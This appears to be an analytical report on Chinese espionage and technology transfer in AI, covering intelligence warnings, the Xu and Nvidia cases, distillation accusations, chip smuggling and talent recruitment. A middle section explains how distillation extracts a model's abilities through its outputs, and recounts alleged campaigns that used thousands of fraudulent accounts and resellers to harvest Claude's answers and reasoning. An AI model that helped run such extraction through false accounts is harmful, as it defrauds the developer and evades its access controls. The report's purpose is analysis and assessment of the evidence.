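In a speech on July 7, 2020, then FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. He said almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases were related to China (Coalition for Prosperous America, *FBI director Christopher Wray on China*).

Counterintelligence covers much more than stolen technology. Axios' *FBI director says China aims to become "world's only superpower"* (2020) reported that the Chinese activities Wray described included hacking the credit agency Equifax, pressuring Americans to censor themselves and economically coercing local officials. In February 2020 Wray had said that about a thousand investigations involved attempted theft of American technology, which is well under half of the China-related total. Neither figure counts AI cases separately.

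Wray's later figures were no higher. In January 2022 he cited more than 2,000 cases and a new one every 12 hours, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022). In October 2023 he again cited more than 2,000 open investigations, according to Fox News' *Insidious Chinese espionage reaches epic scale, British security chief, FBI warn*.

One case every 10 hours comes to about 880 a year, and one every 12 hours to 730. If the FBI opened more than 700 cases a year while the total stayed a little above 2,000, it must have been closing about as many, after roughly three years on average. American prosecutors publicly charge far fewer people a year with spying or stealing for China. Some of the other cases presumably ended because the suspicion was wrong. In others the suspect may have left the country, or the FBI may have had evidence that it didn't want to reveal in court.

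The totals combine these outcomes. They show how often agents found something worth investigating, which depends partly on how many agents the bureau assigns to China. So the slower rate in 2022 is not good evidence that China was spying less.

### The Five Eyes in Silicon Valley

In July 2022 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a joint address with Wray. The text MI5 published includes a warning to people working on AI and other advanced technology that their know-how probably interests the Chinese Communist Party. It also includes a statement by President Xi Jinping that in core technologies where China could not otherwise catch up with the West by 2050, it had to find "asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake". The remark is evidence of a motive for spying, but it is equally consistent with subsidies and aggressive hiring.

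The domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, first appeared together in public on October 17, 2023. The Hoover Institution (2023), which hosted them at Stanford University, reports that they discussed threats to innovation and also met academic and industry partners in Silicon Valley during the visit.

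MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some of them through the networking site LinkedIn, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. He said MI5 had also seen more than 20 Chinese companies consider or attempt to gain access to sensitive British technology through investments. The first figure includes everyone approached, many of whom may not have replied, and doesn't measure what information they gave away.

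Later guidance listed by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates America's intelligence agencies, includes security advice for emerging technology companies from October 2024 and a bulletin on Western start-ups from September 2025. A bulletin from April 2026 covers "non-traditional collectors", people such as academics or businesspeople who gather information for a state without being intelligence officers. Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. US counterintelligence officials issued another bulletin in October 2026.

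### Fake jobs and research grants

Two other warnings from 2026 describe Chinese methods in more detail, though neither is mainly about AI companies. On June 3 the Five Eyes' domestic security services published a joint bulletin, which The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes as the first of its kind. Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* warns that Chinese intelligence officers or their affiliates pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. The Record reports that they have placed thousands of adverts for front companies that claim to be outside China. The Associated Press's *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) lists LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork among the sites they use.

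At first, the work looks like ordinary freelancing. According to ICIJ's *Transnational repression*, the fake recruiters interview the candidate, ask for written reports on various topics, and then move the conversation to a platform they call more secure. Eventually they press for "non-public" information. By then the candidate may have taken money and have a reason to hide the arrangement from an employer.

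The bulletin attributes this campaign to China's military intelligence services rather than to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. The campaign mainly targets government and military personnel, but the bulletin also warns anyone with classified or privileged information. The recruiters want military, political and economic intelligence, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026). A recruiter could use the same method on AI engineers by changing the job title, since an advert for a defence analyst is unlikely to attract them.

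In a warning about universities on September 30, 2026, MI5 named the China General Technology Research Institute as a front for the MSS. More than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute, according to Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). The projects' subjects included AI, cybersecurity and steganography, the technique Xiaoqing Zheng used to hide GE's files in a picture. Security Minister Dan Jarvis told British academics to "end all arrangements" with the institute.

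A funder normally expects to see the results of research it pays for, so sharing them is not in itself theft, but here the deception was about who the funder was. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), a repost of the Guardian's report, quotes MI5 as accepting that many academics had dealt with the institute in good faith. It also reports that MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence. Now that the alert is public, anyone who keeps working with the institute risks prosecution under Britain's National Security Act 2023.

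MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to improve the MSS's technical ability to spy. The research may therefore have given Chinese spies better tools without helping Chinese AI developers much. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert* that China called the allegation "imaginary and purely fabricated". Researchers usually name their funders in their papers, so outsiders may be able to check who took the institute's money, but they can't check the institute's ties to the MSS this way.

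Some evidence comes from outside government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that the security company Proofpoint found China-linked hackers impersonating former American officials and an Anthropic employee. The hackers wrote to American policy researchers who work on AI, then tried to break into their cloud accounts. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but it doesn't depend on classified sources. The choice of targets suggests that the hackers were more interested in what the US government might do about AI than in how to build a model.

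### How an MSS officer approached a GE engineer

Agencies rarely publish a complete account of a recruitment attempt. The fullest public one comes from the American trial of Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in the MSS's Jiangsu branch. From at least 2013, Xu sought technology from Western aviation companies, including GE Aviation, which makes its jet engine fan blades and the casing around them from composite materials.

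The trial evidence shows how Xu and his helpers approached one of GE's engineers:

1. In March 2017 an official at a Chinese aeronautics university contacted the engineer through LinkedIn, and the university invited him to give a talk.
2. The engineer gave the talk in June. Xu met him there under a false name, posing as a member of a provincial association for science and technology, and the engineer received $3,500 for the talk and his travel.
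3. In early 2018 Xu asked for technical details of GE's composite designs and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop.
4. Xu suggested meeting in Europe, where he could copy files from the laptop.

By the third step the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and GE helped choose what he sent. Belgian police arrested Xu when he came to the meeting on April 1, 2018. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2024. Three months later the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange.

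According to the Justice Department, when Xu and his colleagues paid for foreign experts to visit China, they would also copy the computers in the experts' hotel rooms while taking them to dinner. The evidence also linked Xu to an employee at a French engine maker's factory in Suzhou who put malware on a visiting colleague's laptop.

The first two steps look much like normal academic life. Universities often invite engineers to speak and pay their expenses, so an AI researcher would have had little reason to refuse. At that stage, a rule that staff report paid invitations is more useful than security training that tells them to look out for spies. The later request for a list of files was much easier to recognise as spying, but it came only after the engineer had accepted money and met his host in person.

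Xu's conviction confirms that a branch of the MSS pursued commercial technology, used a university as cover and began with a small payment. Similar operations against AI companies are therefore quite plausible, but Xu's targets were in aviation, so his case is not evidence of any particular one.

### Was Nvidia a target?

Officials often call a company a "target" of Chinese intelligence, which can mean anything from general interest in the company to a successful theft. This ambiguity matters a great deal in the allegations about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

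On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is a major Nvidia customer. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) states that, according to the newspaper, she had been "found to be passing intelligence" to China. The newspaper later reported that a classified memo from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, indicated that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset, meaning someone who helps an intelligence service without being one of its officers.

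President Donald Trump announced on November 8 that the FBI was investigating. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, though AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report, says the board ousted him. Trump then declared that Huang was not a security threat and pressed for his reinstatement, and Huang was back as chief executive before the end of the month. China has denied the espionage allegations. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with any crime, and Reuters could not reach her.

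American officials agree on the underlying facts, which include her contact with people associated with the MSS, but they disagree about what those facts mean. Their reported positions are:

- **FBI:** the intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence.
- **CIA:** the reporting does not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but new evidence may emerge.
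- **Rubio's memo:** the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset.
- **Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence:** it is unclear whether she was an asset.

The CIA attributes the contact to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. If many Chinese executives in important industries have such contacts, one executive's contact is weak evidence that she was spying. Other officials think the contact does indicate cooperation with Beijing. AsiaOne reports that cabinet officials never met to discuss the disagreement.

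On November 24 intelligence officials briefed congressional staff. They reportedly did not dispute that she had gathered information for China, but said there was no evidence the MSS had directed her to begin the relationship. Officials don't believe she passed on any "intelligence of significance", according to Deutscher's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account. The briefers reportedly considered the businessman Kang Wei more important and called him a Chinese intelligence asset. The Journal had reported that Kang had known Jensen Huang for more than a decade. The briefing was classified, so the public can't assess the evidence for calling Kang an asset.

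House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors on December 1. The Republican chairs of two of the committees were dissatisfied, and the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee said his testimony showed "willful blindness" to security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The next day, the committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). The interviews may show what Nvidia's leaders knew about the risk and how they handled it. They are less likely to establish what Alice Huang did for Chinese intelligence, since neither man would necessarily know.

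The table compares the allegations with the record in Xu's case.

| | GE Aviation, 2017–2018 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Chinese intelligence seek information? | Yes, the jury found | US officials reportedly did not dispute that Alice Huang gathered information for China |
| Did it recruit someone with access? | It tried, but the engineer was working with the FBI | Rubio's memo reportedly indicated that it had; the FBI reportedly sees no proof |
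| Did company secrets leave? | GE and the FBI controlled what Xu received in 2018 | Nvidia says it has no reason to believe so |
| Did anyone in China use them? | The charges did not require it | No public evidence |

Officials have reportedly accepted that someone collected information on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for China. No public account describes chip designs reaching China, which would matter most for its efforts to catch up. Information about Huang could still be valuable because he had lobbied Washington to relax its limits on chip sales to China, and in January 2026 he won Trump's approval to sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, there. Chinese officials would have liked to know what he expected the White House to allow next.

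The CIA's reporting on Alice Huang focused mainly on her role at Megaspeed, her former employer, and on the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Many officials regard the alleged diversion as a greater threat to national security than any information she collected, according to AsiaOne.

### How much the warnings prove

The Nvidia affair exposed disagreement that official statements normally conceal. The first report said the woman involved had been found to be passing intelligence to China. Less than a month later, officials were reportedly telling Congress that nothing she passed on was significant, and the FBI doubted that she was an asset at all. If only the first account had come out, readers would not have known how contested it was. Other warnings may rest on firmer intelligence, but readers cannot tell when an agency publishes only its conclusion.

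Agencies have good reasons to withhold their evidence. Explaining how MI5 connected a research institute to the MSS, for example, might expose an informant or an intercepted line of communication. Secrecy is therefore not a sign that the evidence is weak, though it means readers have to rely on the agency's record, which is mixed. American courts confirmed the allegations against Xu, but several prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, collapsed.

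A joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence services is much weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached separately by five agencies. The services share intelligence, so all five could be relying on the same source.

Security agencies also compete for money. In April 2023 Wray told members of Congress considering the FBI's budget that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if those staff worked only on China. The comparison may well be accurate, but Wray used it to support a request for funds. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) exaggerates it by comparing the hackers with the entire American cybersecurity workforce, which is vastly larger than the FBI's cyber staff. The article also cites a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That total includes the Ministry of Public Security,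 which runs the country's police, so it doesn't show how many people spy on AI companies.

Former officials made a similar appeal to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, saying that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, that some company executives complain that government help is often one-sided. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies. AI laboratories hold the logs that could reveal a theft, and the agencies know which recruiters and front companies to look for, so poor cooperation would make spying harder for either to detect.

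The strongest reason to take the warnings seriously is that the public rarely learns of successful spying. The public knows how Xu worked because the FBI found his contact in time and Xu travelled to a country that would extradite him. If the engineer had handed over his files and said nothing, there might have been no case. Google's discovery of Linwei Ding's copying also depended on a tip. There could therefore be many more undetected cases than the few dozen known ones.

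They are also compatible with a modest number, so the argument from secrecy can't replace evidence. An analyst who treats every silence as a hidden success would reach the same conclusion whatever China did. Xu's conviction and Proofpoint's findings make it very likely that Chinese intelligence services or hackers linked to China try to collect technology secrets, including secrets about AI. It is much less certain how often they succeed inside AI companies, and the published warnings give no number.

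News reports have described a staff shortage at the FBI, which the bureau denies. If the reports are right, new investigations could fall even as spying increases, and companies might wrongly take the drop as good news.

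## Distillation, chip smuggling and recruitment

Companies and officials often call distillation, chip smuggling and the hiring of foreign experts "theft". None of these requires taking a trade secret, and each mainly falls under a different rule.

| | What the recipient gets | Source | Main rule at issue | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A model's answers | Its developer, often through a reseller | Terms of service | Training data for particular skills |
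| Chip smuggling | Finished chips | A manufacturer that receives full payment | Export controls | Computing capacity |
| Recruitment | A person's skill and memory | The person's former employer | Duties of confidentiality, if the recruit breaks them | Tacit knowledge |

### How distillation works

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A developer with full access to a strong "teacher" model can train a weaker "student" to match those probabilities, by adjusting the student's weights to minimise

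L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

An outside customer usually sees only the text the teacher writes. The student then learns to give a high probability to each token the teacher actually chose. This is the same calculation developers use to train on any other text, so it needs no special software. The work proceeds roughly as follows:

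1. The developer picks a skill, such as fixing faults in computer code, and writes or generates many thousands of prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's reasoning where it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student on the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

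Instead of supplying answers to copy, a teacher model can also generate tasks for the student model to practise on by trial and error, or grade the student's attempts. None of these methods gives the student's developer the teacher's weights, original training data or hardware design. The developer still needs a capable student model and the chips to train it.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

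In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar skills as well as operating a computer and interpreting images. DeepSeek had about 150,000, and used some to make Claude grade answers and others to rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship.

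Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It was confident in the attribution but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check how it separated the companies' requests from those of other customers.

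OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, Just Security reports. In April the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract data from American AI systems, according to The Korea Daily. The government also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, The Next Web reports. The government may have relied partly on what the companies told it, so its accusation may not independently confirm theirs.

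DeepSeek had responded to a similar accusation in 2025, when Nature reviewed its paper on the R1 model. Its researchers said R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. That response does not address the later allegations about Claude, and Anthropic's post includes no reply from any of the three companies.

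### Is distillation theft?

Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as one of breaking "corporate law" and asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic cited only its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to a competitor distilling its models without permission and through false accounts.

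A breach of terms of service is normally a matter for a civil suit. Trade-secret theft requires a secret, and an answer Claude gives a customer is not secret from that customer. The developer's strongest candidate is probably the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which companies often hide or summarise. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

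The US federal definition of "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret includes misrepresentation, which describes a false account quite well, but expressly excludes reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Distillation through false accounts has elements of both, so the definition does not clearly settle whether it is improper.

The nearest precedent for treating distillation as trade-secret theft may be *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used a program to collect millions of quotes from a free life-insurance website. In 2020 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that this could amount to taking the site's secret database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal far more than it agreed to sell. But the quotes were entries in an existing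 database, whereas a model composes its answers on request, and a second model trained on those answers does not contain a copy of the original model's weights.

False identities might also support a charge of fraud, which does not depend on secrecy at all.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Anthropic says recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It gives no measurement and uses the claim to defend export controls. Nobody has published an estimate of how much weaker the three companies' models would have been without Claude's answers, and only the companies could test this.

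Published experiments show that distillation can work very well on a narrow skill. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also used about 800,000 examples, generated largely with R1, to train smaller models. One of these, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6% on a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, and it reached only 47%. DeepSeek was using its own model's answers, so the experiment is not evidence about theft, but it gives an idea of how much a strong model's answers can improve a smaller one.

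The 800,000 examples also give a yardstick for Anthropic's counts. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of that number, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times as many. The comparison is rough, because an exchange may be useless for training, and a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges. Still, the three accusations clearly differ in significance. On this evidence, distillation could have helped MiniMax's coding models a good deal, but DeepSeek is unlikely to owe much of its general progress to so few exchanges, unless it collected many more that Anthropic missed.

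Sceptics can also point to the limits of imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which at first impressed human raters, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than collecting more answers. The study predates models that write out long chains of reasoning, and training on those chains seems to teach a model much more than training on short answers. The finding about coverage is harder to dismiss, because the imitating model still needs broad knowledge from its earlier training.

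Distillation also makes a company dependent on its competitor's release schedule. The company can't distil a model that the competitor hasn't released, and it has to repeat the work after each new release, as MiniMax apparently did. Further training by trial and error may let the student model outperform its teacher on some tasks, but this requires a lot of computing power.

### Why smuggled chips are not stolen secrets

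Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. American companies need a licence to export the best ones to China. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, and servers containing them, as restricted products in the largest current case.

A smuggler breaks the law by sending an export-controlled chip to a forbidden destination or by lying about where it is going. The chip is an ordinary product, and a buyer in Shanghai learns no more about its design than a lawful buyer in Singapore. Even so, conspiracy to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, five more than economic espionage.

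In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To satisfy Super Micro's auditors, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Security cameras recorded Sun using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

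Press reports usually value the scheme at $2.5 billion, which is the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment gives a figure for servers actually diverted to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there. If a server with eight advanced chips cost about $400,000, that would be around 10,000 chips, or five times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. If the allegation is true, a few weeks of smuggling could therefore equip a serious AI developer.

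Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was set for November 2 (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*), but has moved to March 2027 because Super Micro received a subpoena that might matter to his defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

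### The Nvidia manager in Taiwan

A separate Taiwanese case involves an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors identify only by the surname Chang. They searched his home and workplace, questioned him on July 24, 2026, and then detained him on suspicion of forgery and breach of trust, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in widening China chip smuggling probe*.

They indicted him and several others on August 24. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) counts nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. Prosecutors say 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China:

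- 50 through Indonesia;
- 16 directly;
- 8 through Japan and then Hong Kong.

Another 56 servers never left Taiwan. Prosecutors said the export rules require staff to visit the customer and check for any sale of more than eight such servers. Some defendants allegedly set up fake websites to pass the review. Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorised the chips' release, and they want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

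Unlike the insiders in the trade-secret cases, Chang allegedly misused his power to approve a sale. A company that watches only for employees copying files would miss this kind of abuse. Two of the defendants are former employees of Super Micro, which says their arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold about 600 chips, far fewer than in the American case.

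### Megaspeed's chips

The inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company where Alice Huang was an executive, may involve larger quantities but has produced less evidence. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. It is not publicly known how many of those chips, if any, went to China.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, turned up in late November 2026 in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told Congress on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. His denial carries little weight if the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee is right about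 his interview. According to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

The next day the committee asked Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). One party selected the excerpts in both accounts from closed-door interviews. Neither account explains how the chips got to Shanghai, and a chip in a building linked to a former executive could have come from another seller.

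Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Korea Daily cites a Reuters analysis that found Chinese data-centre projects worth more than 23 billion yuan tied to Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 chips. That sum is a poor measure of smuggling because Nvidia designed the H800 for China and sold it there lawfully until late 2023, and the American government approved sales of the H200 in January 2026. The same article makes a more relevant claim, that American non-profit researchers found evidence of DeepSeek and Moonshot using Blackwell chips, but it gives neither the number of chips nor their location.

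### What talent programmes pay for

Recruiting people requires no fake accounts or falsified shipping papers. China's best-known talent programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. It typically gave an established researcher a million-yuan bonus, research funds and help with housing. It was also open to people who kept their jobs abroad. Other national and local programmes support founders with grants or office space.

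At the upper end of recruitment deals, Wuhan University of Technology offered the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber a contract with up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, Lieber was to train young researchers, publish articles and apply for patents in the university's name.

Accepting such an offer is not itself a crime in the United States. A jury convicted Lieber in 2021 of lying to investigators about the programme and of tax offences, but prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on anyone's secrets. Universities and companies may require staff to disclose outside posts, and a 2022 law bars researchers from federal grants if they belong to programmes it defines as malign. The definition covers contracts from certain countries, including China, that reward members for transferring technology without authorisation or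 forbid them to leave. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help develop or produce certain advanced chips in China, even if they contribute only their knowledge.

A link to a talent programme can become evidence of intent when the person has also taken secrets. The Next Web notes that prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship, and a talent-programme file may contain all three. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical on coatings for the inside of drinks cans, took the formulas for a company she planned to start with a Chinese manufacturer. In return for the technology, the manufacturer was to help her win a Thousand Talents award. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the verdict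 in 2023 but ordered a new sentence.

Linwei Ding's application was much weaker evidence because it came more than seven months after the last upload listed in the charges. The contents of an application also matter, since listing a researcher's publications suggests an ordinary job search, while offering an employer's unpublished process suggests the applicant is trying to sell it.

### The former ASML engineers

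China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the hardest case to classify. Only ASML makes these chip-printing machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to export one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

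Reuters reported that from 2019 China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and subsidies for buying a home. Recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers were attractive recruits because they knew a great deal and had few remaining ties to the company. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and found former colleagues at the site also using aliases.

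The project used false names to hide who worked there but, as with CXMT's Korean recruits, this does not show that anyone brought documents with them.

The engineers' legal obligations to ASML are hard to determine. European law, like American law, separates an employer's secrets from the skills that people acquire honestly at work. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Someone who spent years on that problem knows which approaches failed. The exact ASML laser settings that an engineer remembers are probably a trade secret, while a general sense of which designs are worth trying is probably skill. Most useful knowledge falls between the two, and even a well-meaning engineer may not be able to separate them. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but the company would struggle to enforce one against a person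 working under another name in Shenzhen.

The project drew on physical parts as well as memory. Reuters described about 100 recent graduates taking apart components and putting them back together while cameras filmed their desks. Some parts came from older ASML machines, and others from the Japanese manufacturers Nikon and Canon through second-hand markets. Trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering a lawfully bought machine, but obtaining a restricted part through an intermediary may still break export law. A single prototype could therefore combine lawful experience, protected secrets and smuggled components, in proportions unknown outside the laboratory.

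The engineers probably contributed a lot, since the team got a working light source years earlier than many Western analysts had expected. But there is still a delay, because recruits can't supply everything the project needs. An EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, and an engineer who knows how such a mirror must perform may not know how to polish one.

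## Lawful routes: papers, open models, people and purchases

Researchers usually cite the work they build on, so lawful technology transfer often leaves a better record than theft. Papers, code repositories, author lists and company accounts indicate what reached Chinese developers, when it arrived, and how much they had to add before they could use it.

### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

After each batch of training examples, the training software computes a gradient, a set of numbers that shows which direction to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For years most developers used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately.

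Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and several collaborators published in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and works on the whole grid at once. Each training step has three parts:

1. Add the new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones: M_t = 0.95 M_{t−1} + G_t.
2. Even out the result. Every matrix has the form M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with O ≈ UVᵀ, in which all directions have the same strength.
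3. Subtract a small multiple of O from the weights: W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t.

Without the second part, a few dominant directions would make up most of each change, and the model would be slow to learn rarer patterns. Because calculating U and V exactly would take too long, Muon scales M down and applies the formula X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X five times, which gets close enough. The formula consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

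Jordan posted the definition on the social network X on October 4, 2024. Eleven days later, Muon set a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon improved training speed by 35% over AdamW, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used free AI software library. Anyone could install the code from Jordan's public repository, *Muon optimizer*. Jordan said at the time that he did not know whether the method would work on models with more than 20 billion parameters, or how to spread the calculation over a large cluster.

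Moonshot's researchers addressed both problems in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, February 24, 2025). They found that Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs because some weights grew too large, so they reduced every weight slightly at each step. They also found that the size of Muon's changes to a weight matrix depended on the matrix's shape, and they added a factor to cancel this effect. Finally, they divided the calculation among many chips. With these additions, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the computation. Moonshot published its code and a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

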